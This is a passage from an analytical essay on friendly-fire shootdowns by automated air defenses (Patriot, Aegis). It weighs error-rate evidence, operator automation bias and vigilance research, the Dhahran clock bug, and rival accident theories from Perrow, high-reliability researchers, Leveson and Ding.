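With the original error rate but 900 enemy missiles instead of nine, fewer than one in 200 objects labeled hostile would be a friendly aircraft. Trusting the software makes some sense in an attack of that size.

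The value of a second check also depends on the number of missiles. Suppose a check catches nine in ten false labels but also leads crews to dismiss one real missile in 20. With nine missiles, it would spare about 3.7 friendly aircraft and let through 0.45 missiles on average. Most commanders would probably accept that, even in 2003, when they feared chemical warheads. With 900 missiles, it would still spare about 3.7 aircraft but let through an average of 45 missiles.

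### Ukraine and the Red Sea

Air defenders have fired far more often since 2022 than they did in Iraq, but the public figures are less useful for measuring errors. Ukraine's air force regularly publishes counts of the Russian missiles and drones it says it has shot down. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts without also knowing how many friendly flights and mistaken shots there were.

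The US Navy has released somewhat more about its fight against the Houthis. In January 2025, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded its surface forces, said ships had fired 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6s, 20 missiles of two other types and 160 five-inch shells over 15 months. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* adds that Navy ships, aircraft and submarines had engaged more than 400 drones and missiles.

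McLane's total of 380 probably counts rounds, since it is exactly the sum of 220 missiles and 160 shells, although the news site Military.com described it as "380 separate engagements" in *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025). McLane also said that crews fired about two rounds per incoming missile. If that holds for all 220 missiles, they went to about 110 targets. USS Gettysburg's crew fired at two friendly jets, which gives an error rate of 2 in 110, or about 2 percent, with an interval from 0.2 to 6 percent. Dividing the two missiles by 380 rounds instead gives about 0.5 percent. The crew fired both missiles within about a minute, so they may be better counted as a single mistake.

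Houthi attacks gave the Aegis ships many more real targets than Patriot had, which lowers the share of mistakes among shots whatever the quality of the identification. The difference between 2 percent and 18 percent therefore does not mean that Aegis is nine times safer than Patriot. A fair comparison needs the number of friendly aircraft that passed within range of the ships, which the Navy has not published.

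A single ship's record is even weaker evidence of the error rate. USS Spruance shot down 13 missiles and drones on its deployment, according to McLane. A record of 13 engagements with no mistakes is consistent with a true error rate as high as 20 percent.

The Navy almost certainly has better numbers. TWZ reports that analysts now process a ship's data within about 48 hours of an engagement, down from about 40 days at the start of the campaign. Those data should show which mode a ship was in and which tracks were misidentified, so the Navy could count mistakes that never led to a shot.

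In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired at an American drone that was flying with its transponder off, and failed to bring it down. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Navy Times, 2024) reports that a German military news site broke the story and that the crew had asked nearby allies about the drone before firing. According to the broadcaster DW, the German defense ministry said the drone's identity became clear only in hindsight. Bruxelles2 (2024), a European defense news site, quotes a German official as saying that the decision to fire followed agreed rules and came after consultation with command. This suggests that a person made the decision rather than an automatic mode, a detail that officials seldom disclose.

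### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, in a campaign the US military called Operation Epic Fury. At 7:03 a.m. local time on March 2, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" the same day in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

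Many people took this to mean missiles fired from the ground. Kuwait has the Patriot system, and it featured in early rumors, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026). Anyone updating a list of friendly-fire shootdowns that evening might well have attributed three to Patriot, more than it caused in the whole 2003 invasion.

Within two days the account had changed. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed US official said one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets. Air Data News points out that CENTCOM had never specified whether the weapons came from the ground or the air. The original statement could be true in either case, because a fighter on patrol is part of a country's air defenses.

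The physical evidence favors a fighter as the source of the shot. A video that TWZ considers probably genuine shows an F/A-18 close to an F-15E that has just been hit, and the small explosion and tail damage fit a short-range heat-seeking missile. This is good evidence for one air-to-air shot but does not establish that the same pilot shot down all three aircraft. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, still called that claim "uncorroborated" after June 17.

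It is harder to explain why a pilot would make this mistake three times. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that an accidental launch could account for one loss but not for three. Three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their low-level raid on a US base had confused the Kuwaitis, but they had an obvious interest in taking credit. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* attributes the losses to allies fighting the same battle with separate, unconnected air pictures. That is plausible, but nobody has published the evidence needed to confirm it.

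CENTCOM had released no final finding by December 6, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire but gives no cause for the friendly fire. It is the most complete public list of American aircraft losses in the war, with 81 lost or damaged, and includes no other friendly-fire case. If the F/A-18 account is right, there are no confirmed US aircraft losses to friendly ground or ship defenses in this war. The true number could be higher, because the list gives no cause for most of the 45 lost MQ-9 drones.

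Friendly aircraft may have brought down four US fighters. On December 4 a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, and a preliminary assessment attributes the loss to another US aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). In 1994 two US fighter pilots misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by sight over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people. The error rate of automatic modes should therefore be compared with the rate at which people make the same mistake.

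### What the counts leave out

The most important detail missing from the records is which mode the system was in. Even after two national investigations of the Tornado case, the public evidence on whether the battery was in automatic mode is indirect. Equipment also changes between wars. After 2003 the Army gave Patriot a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents automatic fire until an operator consents to engage a particular track. According to Hawley, it does what putting launchers in standby was meant to do "without the downside". Adding later Patriot engagements to the 2003 figures would therefore mix weapons that work differently.

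Anyone who searches the records for "friendly fire" will now also have to search for "incorrect targeting", the term the Pentagon replaced it with in December 2026, according to Arab News' *US Defense Department replaces ‘friendly fire’ with ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026). Governments at war also have reasons to inflate their successes. Iran's army says its air defenses have hit more than 370 enemy aircraft, according to Press TV's *Iran Air Defense says 370 enemy aircraft struck in US-Israeli war* (2026). The American list of 81 leaves out Israeli aircraft, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

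Better counts would still not settle whether Perrow is right. His theory doesn't specify how often accidents should happen, so it is equally compatible with one fratricide in a million observations and with a hundred. A high rate would not prove it either, because ordinary component failures can also cause many accidents. Only the way each accident unfolded can show whether it was a component failure or the kind of accident Perrow describes.

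Counts could in principle show whether human approval reduces fratricide, but only with a very large number of sorties. Suppose that automatic mode causes one shootdown per 20,500 friendly sorties and that an approval step halves this rate. A study would need about 68 shootdowns to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. That would take some 1.9 million sorties, split evenly between the two modes, or about 45 times as many as in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

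Exercises are a more realistic source, because the organizers know where every aircraft is and can record each wrong label without anyone getting hurt. A military spokesperson told Boese that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and made more "simulated, unintended engagements" in April 2002. The spokesperson did not say how many friendly aircraft Patriot classified correctly in either exercise.

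## Studies of operators who supervise automatic fire

Too few shootdowns have occurred to show whether human approval prevents them, but researchers can watch operators at work and test them on simulated aircraft. An operator adds slack only if they notice that a track needs attention, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act, all within the decision time.

### Approving a shot and vetoing one

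*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a class presentation at MIT, gives rough times for the steps of a Patriot engagement. Detecting a ballistic missile takes about 20 seconds, checking and identifying it takes 10 to 60, and choosing a launcher and loading data into its missile takes another 20. Iraq's Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes.

Suppose a crew must approve a shot at a missile that flies for 180 seconds, and the interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach it. The interceptor must launch by second 150. Detection and launcher selection take 40 seconds, which leaves the crew 110. If the operator takes 5 seconds to notice the track, 60 to check it, 10 to decide and 2 to press the button, approval takes 77 seconds and leaves 33 to spare.

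Now suppose the battery is in automatic mode and the computer has mistaken a friendly jet for a missile. The system fires 20 seconds after the symbol appears, the interceptor flies for 30 seconds, and the operator can abort it until 5 seconds before impact. The operator therefore has 45 seconds from the symbol's appearance to stop the shot, so the same 77 seconds of work would end 32 seconds too late. With a 10-second check, the work would take 27 seconds, and the operator could abort the interceptor 7 seconds after launch.

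The operator also has to get each task right. Suppose operators do each of the four tasks correctly nine times in ten, and that a mistake in understanding or deciding leads them to the wrong choice. A veto succeeds only if all four tasks go well, which happens about 66 percent of the time. If the system needs approval to fire, a mistaken shot happens only if the operator notices the track, misjudges it and presses the button.

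| | Operator must approve | Operator can veto |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly jet labeled as a missile: the system fires anyway | 15 percent | 34 percent |
| Real missile: the system does not fire, or the operator aborts | 34 percent | 15 percent |

These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that errors in different tasks are independent. Under these assumptions, requiring approval more than halves the risk to the jet and more than doubles the chance that a real missile gets through unopposed. The results also depend on operators judging equally well in both modes. Research on Patriot crews suggests that they do not, because people who mostly watch a machine lose some of the skill they need to correct it.

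### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators alert at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and fall reading documents from the shootdown inquiries, interviewing people around Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot crews train.

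They traced the problem to Patriot's development. The designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. According to Hawley, the designers gave little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's known misclassifications but never tested this.

Operators were badly placed to catch the automatic system's errors. Hawley argues that people cannot watch a screen closely for hours when almost nothing happens, and that a long run without trouble makes them less inclined to check. Operators who no longer control each step are also slower to notice an abnormal situation and take over, and their skills fade with disuse. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which a person must step in are the hardest to train for.

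The Army's training made this worse. Crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to set up the equipment, by mastering a fixed routine. The Army's investigators criticized these "rote drills", and Hawley thinks the drills made the crews as "brittle" as the software. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had also shortened training and put less experienced people on the crews.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If a crew approves whatever the computer recommends, and takes five seconds to do so, semi-automatic mode is automatic mode with a five-second delay. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but had learned to trust the system.

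Most of this evidence is expert assessment rather than controlled experiment. Hawley's team studied two shootdowns after the fact and could not compare the crews involved with better-trained crews facing the same tracks. Crews with similar training also engaged nine real missiles, so the training suited part of the job.

Hawley had made the argument before the shootdowns, in a 1992 paper on the dangers of automating air defense. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in 2003. But he concedes that specialists in his field predict the kinds of error much better than their number or timing. Forecasts that don't specify how often errors will occur are hard to prove wrong, a problem they share with Perrow's theory.

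### Patriot training after 2003

After the shootdowns, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It gave trainees practice with incidents like those of 2003 and added oversight of decisions to fire. It also tried a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, similar to the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, so that engagements would no longer depend on two people in a van.

The Army intended a software upgrade called PDB-6 to correct many of the faults from the war. Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare for its test until the summer of 2006, and saw crews complete their training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent". DOT&E found that PDB-6 increased some operators' workload and demanded more expertise than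 the Army's training standard provided.

In the test of the PDB-7 upgrade, which ended in January 2013, DOT&E found the training inadequate for complex engagements, as it had in the tests of PDB-6 and PDB-6.5. The Army had made the problem worse by transferring many of the unit's experienced operators before the test. DOT&E repeated the finding for PDB-8 in 2017, even though Patriot hit all five of its targets in the flight tests.

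Hits on a test range are as weak a sign of safety from fratricide for Patriot as they were for IBCS, so that result involves no contradiction. DOT&E was still urging the Army to launch targets without warning the crews and to test Patriot in exercises with many kinds of aircraft. Both changes would bring testing closer to the conditions of 2003.

DOT&E's findings are important support for Hawley because they come from a separate office and cover about a decade. But the public summaries give no error rates, and DOT&E put the full PDB-8 results in a classified report in April 2018. It is also hard to tell a weak crew from a confusing system when only one crew uses one version of the system. Hawley warns that poor preparation before a test makes the results hard to interpret.

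He blames the slow progress partly on how the Army handled test results. The program manager had to produce a plan to fix any faulty equipment that a test exposed, but the evaluators judged that they had no authority to demand a plan from the commands responsible when a test exposed poor training.

Hawley's team also ran a trial of "deliberate practice" with soldiers from a working Patriot unit, using expert instructors and exercises meant to build judgment. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley calls the results positive but gives no scores. Units could get the extra training equipment afterward, but the Army did little to adopt the method. Its personnel system also kept moving soldiers to other jobs, although reaching even a basic professional standard takes several years of full-time work.

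### The Navy's stress program

The US Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program after the attack on USS Stark and the shootdown of an airliner by USS Vincennes. The program tested training and displays for officers in a ship's combat information center.

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explained why it is hard for the officers to identify an aircraft and judge its intent. About 12 variables help, but two or three alone are seldom enough. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat and one below 10,000 feet is more likely to be, but many fly in between, including Flight 655, which was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit it. An officer following several aircraft, with up to a dozen changing facts about each, has more to remember than anyone can.

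The program's experimental display therefore showed how an aircraft's data had changed over time. The Vincennes crew had no such history for altitude. The designers based the display on two ways experienced people assess a situation: matching it to patterns they remember and building a story that explains the evidence. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) reported that the existing systems had served experienced officers poorly in baseline tests.

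Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that by 1999 the program had found that its training and its display each improved performance under stress. They do not give the size of the gains. Most of the training experiments used teams of three or five people, and the display experiments used pairs playing the captain and the tactical action officer.

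The researchers were then testing the new display and the training together. They planned to have eight six-person teams use an ordinary simulator, and eight more use the new display and receive about five and a half hours of training. The participants were experienced naval officers studying to become department heads. Each team would handle four 30-minute air defense scenarios set in the Persian Gulf, while observers scored how accurately and promptly it worked from detection to engagement.

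The training let a team replay a scenario and pause it at a difficult moment. In one such situation, the crew was not allowed to warn an approaching aircraft until it had left its own country's airspace, but by then it might already be close enough to fire. Less experienced students often handled this badly, and the replay let them plan what to do next time.

With eight teams in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, of roughly one and a half standard deviations. In earlier work, observers had also struggled to agree on their scores. Johnston and her colleagues described the plan when four teams had finished, and reported no results.

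The Navy would have learned little about vigilance even from a clear success. The scenarios lasted half an hour, and the participants knew something would happen. They also made the decisions themselves instead of watching a machine make them. To reproduce Vane's problem, researchers would have to keep a crew at the console for most of a day before anything appeared.

### Experiments with identification aids

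Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other information. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an airplane's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadet then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomly made half of the advice right and half wrong.

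The study compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from a sample of 9,000 people in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9 percent). Both trial totals apparently include trials in which the AI was right. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, and after adjusting for differences such as age and skill, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

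Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. They conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice, but the figures may not support this. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and about four rounds in nine came with AI advice, so the whole group did roughly 520 easier rounds with advice. The cadets' 516 trials must therefore include nearly all of these, even those in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as rejecting correct advice.

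The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better supported, though its cause is uncertain. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52 percent, about what guessing would give. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, but the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may have helped, but the experiment cannot confirm this because participants were not randomly assigned to attend West Point.

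Cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described their adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Patriot crews might likewise have been more careful in 2003 if the Army had told all of them about the false tracks it had already seen.

A medical experiment hints at how time pressure may affect people who use automated advice. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), practitioners estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, or 12 percent, they followed the AI's advice and reversed their earlier judgment of whether the share was above 25 percent. When the advice was harmful, their average error was 27.8 percentage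 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. But time pressure had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy.

In some ways, cadets are good substitutes for a Patriot crew. Bode and Watts quote Scharre as saying that the person who made the decision in the Tornado shootdown was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. The cadets averaged almost 23 and will become second lieutenants when they graduate. The civilians who were nearly guessing are a poorer match. The Navy's department-head students are probably the best match, though there were few of them.

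However, the cadets had not been trained to trust one particular system, and no missile would hit them if they were wrong. Their AI was also wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. A real crew, used to a system that is usually right, would therefore probably accept more of its mistakes than the cadets did.

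The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice. It could not test whether they would step in when a machine acts without asking, which is what an operator with a veto must do. Evidence on that task still comes mainly from accidents and Hawley's observations.

### Too little trust

Operators can also trust a system too little. Hawley calls this being "too closely on-the-loop" and thinks it could be disastrous in a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive together.

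In the earlier example, the crew had 110 seconds to approve a shot at one ballistic missile. If eight arrive at once and the operator spends 30 seconds on each, the operator approves three shots in time and nobody fires at the other five missiles. At 10 seconds each, the operator could approve all eight in time, but might not notice that one of them is a friendly jet. Only automatic mode removes this queue, which is why Hawley supports it for such attacks.

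Bertuccelli wondered why crews kept using automatic mode when they knew the radar produced false targets. One possible answer was that a mistaken shot would kill fewer than 10 people, while a missile that got through might kill thousands. If a missile that gets through would kill *L* people and a mistaken shot would kill *F*, firing minimizes expected deaths whenever the probability that the target is real exceeds *F*/(*F* + *L*). When the mistaken shot would hit a two-person jet, this threshold is 0.2 percent if the missile would kill 1,000 people and 29 percent if it would kill five.

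A crew that feared chemical warheads might therefore have had good reason to fire at a symbol it strongly doubted, so its trust in Patriot was not necessarily all bias. But the formula compares firing now with never firing. If there is time for another look, the crew can check the track and still launch. The formula can therefore justify firing on weak evidence at the last useful moment, but not the "engage early" rule that the Army taught.

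Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes case as an example of too little trust, but they overstate what Aegis did when they say that it correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Aegis had recorded the civilian code and the climb, but Bode and Watts point out that the official inquiry found the system could not determine an aircraft's type and left that to human judgment.

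### Is human control only nominal?

Bode and Watts argue that in some air defense engagements human control has become "meaningless", because operators have too little time and information to question the machine's output. They compare the Vincennes case and the two Patriot shootdowns with two later losses of airliners.

In July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launch vehicle was apparently operating without its usual command vehicle and separate radar, so its crew probably had little way of telling an airliner from a military transport. In January 2020 the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176. They had heard that cruise missiles were coming, could not reach their commanders, and had about 10 seconds to interpret the radar data.

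Bode and Watts think people too readily call such cases human error when the system's design has set the operators up to fail. They argue that control is meaningful only if operators know how the system picks targets and where it goes wrong, understand the situation around them, and can question the system's choice.

The cases Bode and Watts discuss are better evidence that operators acted on bad information than that automatic systems fired without a human decision. Nobody has established which mode the Buk was in. Bode and Watts think the Tor-M1 was more likely in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should have distinguished them. Captain Rogers decided to fire on Flight 655. Only the F/A-18 shootdown clearly involved an automatic launch that the responsible officer did not intend.

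They also chose prominent failures, which cannot show how often operators succeed. When a crew decides against firing, there is no wreckage and seldom an inquiry. If operators stopped nine out of ten mistaken shots, they would prevent 36 for every four shootdowns. The record would show the same four shootdowns if operators had stopped none.

A few decisions not to fire are known because they happened close to a shootdown. The captain of USS Sides judged that Flight 655 was not a threat, and two Patriot crews held fire on false missile symbols in 2003, according to Riggs. Nobody has published a count of such cases, so the public evidence cannot establish whether operators usually catch mistaken shots.

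The two Patriot crews fit Bode and Watts's conditions fairly well, because one crew had time to question its display and the other had learned to do so.

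## Rival explanations of the same shootdowns

Investigators can agree on every event in a shootdown and still disagree about its cause. Perrow's theory attributes it to the way a system's parts interact, and high-reliability theory to the habits of the organization that runs the system. The engineer Nancy Leveson looks for missing controls at every level from the operator to the top headquarters. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces the cause back to how the armed forces bought and developed the software.

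The theories also differ on whether anyone could have foreseen the path an accident took. If Perrow is right about an accident, nobody could have, while his rivals expect to find that somebody could have and often did. Evidence of who knew what, and when, therefore helps to test the explanations. That evidence is unusually good for a Patriot failure in 1991, when a battery did not fire.

### The clock at Dhahran

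On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery covering the area did not engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, traces the failure to the battery's computer.

When Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. It then processed only echoes from the range gate, a small area around that point. The computer confirmed an object inside the gate as a Scud and ignored anything outside.

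The computer counted tenths of a second from when the crew switched it on, and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, and the computer cut it off to fit a 24-bit register. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 8 hours the clock was 0.0275 seconds slow. After 100 hours it was 0.3433 seconds slow, which by GAO's figures moved the gate 687 meters.

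Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses, and if both times are low by one part in a million, the interval is low by the same proportion, which is too small an error to matter. The error mattered because programmers had added a more accurate conversion in only some of the half dozen or so places where the program needed it. They had made this change when they adapted Patriot to fast ballistic missiles.

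Suppose two pulses are one second apart after 100 hours. If the computer converts both times the old way, the two errors nearly cancel and it gets an interval of 0.999999 seconds. But the new conversion was added to only one part of the program. If the computer converts the first time the old way and the second the new way, the errors no longer cancel and it gets 1.3433 seconds.

That is close to what Perrow means by an unplanned interaction, and it also depended on how crews used the battery. The designers expected Patriot to spend only a few hours at one site before moving to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia the batteries guarded fixed sites, and this one had been running for more than 100 hours.

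By the day of the attack, however, the Army knew about the fault:

- **February 11.** The office in charge of Patriot received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. Patriot loses a Scud at 50 percent, so simple proportion gives a limit of 20 hours. Officials did not do this calculation.
- **February 16.** The office released corrected software.
- **February 21.** It warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not tell them how long was too long.
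- **February 26.** The software reached Dhahran, a day late.

The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) cites Army documents dating the software's arrival in Saudi Arabia to February 24. Both dates could be right if the software then took two days to reach Dhahran, arriving on February 26.

Switching the computer off and on would have reset the clock and taken 60 to 90 seconds. Someone could have told the crew to do this during the two weeks before the attack. According to The Seattle Times, the battalion's commander could see that the battery was not tracking the Scud when it was about 20 miles from the air base. A Scud covers that distance in less than 20 seconds, so by then the crew had no time to restart the computer.

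The programmers did not foresee the interaction that produced the software fault at Dhahran, but the fault was foreseeable by the time people were killed. Army investigators considered the software the most likely cause, though they said they would never know the exact cause for sure.

Ding uses the case against both older theories. He argues that it was not a normal accident, because specialists understood the fault and had a fix, and that a better Army culture could not have prevented it, because the problem was the distance between soldiers and programmers. He is right about the first point, but the second is doubtful. US commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used recorders on the same equipment and found the fault, which suggests that an organization's curiosity about its equipment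 does matter.

The Army had also modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict as it learned from users. This is closer to the quick revision Ding recommends than to the slow process he blames. One of these wartime changes seems to have introduced the mismatch.

### Warnings before the Patriot shootdowns

Scharre and Hawley both call the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 normal accidents, but the history of warnings supports that description for only one of them.

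Scharre counts three failures in the Tornado shootdown: the computer mislabeled the aircraft, the IFF failed, and the operator trusted the machine. He concedes that the last two were preventable and says only that the mislabeling "may not have been". But Ding quotes him as writing that operational tests had already identified the risk of mislabeling, and that nobody had corrected it or trained operators for it. The weakness of IFF was also known, and pilots were afraid to fly near Patriot batteries because the radars so often locked on to them. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in automatic mode from as early as the 1991 war.

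Hawley defines normal accidents by their "multiple and unexpected interactions", yet he says the shootdowns did not surprise him and that his 1992 paper had warned of such errors. These claims are compatible if he foresaw the kind of accident but not the sequence of events that would lead to it. Perrow also predicted kinds of accident, so a general warning does not refute Perrow's theory.

For the Tornado, though, foreseeing the kind of accident meant foreseeing nearly the whole sequence of events, in which the computer misidentifies a jet and a crew trained to trust it fires. The sequence that led to the F/A-18's loss also included commanders holding launchers in standby while the system was in automatic. Nobody in 1992 could have foreseen that, because commanders adopted this safeguard only after the Tornado was lost.

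Ding also finds that Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown best and the Tornado shootdown poorly. He attributes the surprise to the "ghost tracks" that nearby radars can create, which he calls relatively unpredictable. That seems wrong, since the battalion had seen false missile tracks for weeks before the invasion. The tactical director was instead surprised that an order to ready the launchers would make one of them fire.

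Scharre also argues that with millions of chances for a mistake, even a very unlikely failure becomes almost inevitable. The arithmetic is right. At a rate of one failure per million observations, 2.5 million observations give a 92 percent chance of at least one failure. But the same calculation applies to a simple fault such as a bad fuse, so it is a good reason to expect accidents without being evidence that complexity causes them.

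### Wary organizations

High-reliability theory developed as an optimistic answer to Perrow. Todd La Porte and other American researchers studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which run complex and risky operations under time pressure. *Organizing for Reliability*, an account of how the research began, describes the best of these organizations as "nearly error free". Rochlin, the critic of the Vincennes investigation, was one of the early contributors to the research.

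Karl Weick and his colleagues later described the members of these organizations as preoccupied with failure and reluctant to accept simple explanations. They pay close attention to current operations, prepare to recover from mistakes, and defer to the people with the most experience, whatever their rank. Hawley sums up the attitude as "intelligent wariness". He says that Patriot units were not high-reliability organizations in 2003 and still were not in 2017.

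If the theory is right, the same equipment should be safer when its operators are wary, and there is some evidence for this. The crew of USS Coontz got ready for an Iraqi jet that behaved much like the one that attacked USS Stark, and Israel found the clock fault using its recorders. By contrast, the strike group around USS Gettysburg tolerated faults in IFF and Link 16 for weeks. A fellow officer told Newsweek that the tactical officer aboard Vincennes was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen for sticky notes.

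Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that high reliability researchers chose organizations with good safety records and then attributed those records to the habits they found there. Organizations with bad records may have the same habits. The researchers also studied carriers in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence. The Gettysburg shootdown happened in a carrier's own strike group on a night of combat, when the crews could not postpone the drone and missile attacks.

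Their best point is that a Patriot operator lacks the safe option that lets junior sailors on a carrier act freely. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing. This works because the sailor can only keep the aircraft in the air, which is almost always safe because the sky around a carrier is usually empty. For a Patriot operator, holding fire is safe only if the track is friendly.

High-reliability theorists also value experienced people who work around bad procedures. Putting Patriot's launchers in standby was one such workaround, and it contributed to a pilot's death. Ding describes another on the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which hit a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its captain did not fully understand the automated steering system and was used to running it in backup mode, which removed some built-in safeguards. Wariness probably reduces accidents, but a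 wary person who misunderstands the machine can make things worse.

### Missing constraints

Leveson and colleagues think that parts working as specified can combine to cause an accident, and that Perrow and his high-reliability critics both miss this because they assume accidents begin when something fails. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced a brief signal that its software treated as touchdown. The software shut down the engines, as it was designed to do after a landing, and the spacecraft crashed. Patriot's computer likewise followed its criteria when it labeled the Tornado a missile.

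Leveson's model therefore starts from constraints, the conditions that must hold for a system to be safe, such as "do not fire at friendly aircraft." People and computers at each level of an organization enforce the constraints by giving commands to the level below and getting information back. Each relies on a mental or programmed model of what they control. Accidents happen when a constraint is missing, when a command is wrong, late or not followed, or when one of these models no longer matches reality.

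McCarthy, whose thesis Leveson supervised, applied this model to the Tornado and found gaps at seven levels:

| Level | Missing or weak control | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery | No Mode 1 codes; criteria for missiles too broad | Encrypted IFF would be enough to identify friends |
| Tornado crew | No warning of the IFF failure | The IFF was working |
| Patriot battalion | Did not tell the battery to narrow its criteria | Possibly that an isolated battery could still recognize friends |
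| British air wing | Tested only Mode 4 before takeoff; did not catch the fault in flight | The pilots would learn of any fault |
| Land headquarters | Did not give the battery a full air picture | None identified |
| Air headquarters | Approach procedures ignored the Patriot batteries | None identified |
| Joint headquarters | Weak policies on IFF checks and on aircraft near batteries | Testing IFF on the ground was enough |

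Some of McCarthy's analysis goes beyond the British inquiry. He points out that although the battalion had no data link to the battery, it could have sent narrower criteria by voice for the crew to type in. He also found a weakness in how ground crews check IFF. If the people who load the codes also test them, they will presumably use the same codes for both, so a wrong set would pass. He recommends an independent check.

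McCarthy had no new evidence, however, and worked mainly from the British summary and the Defense Science Board's report. He could not establish why the land and air headquarters failed to coordinate even though they had liaison staff at each other's sites, and he mostly inferred the breakdown at that level from the shootdown itself. His method is better at producing remedies, since every gap in the table suggests one, than at showing which gaps mattered. An analyst could probably find imperfect control at seven levels around a battery that never shot down a friendly aircraft.

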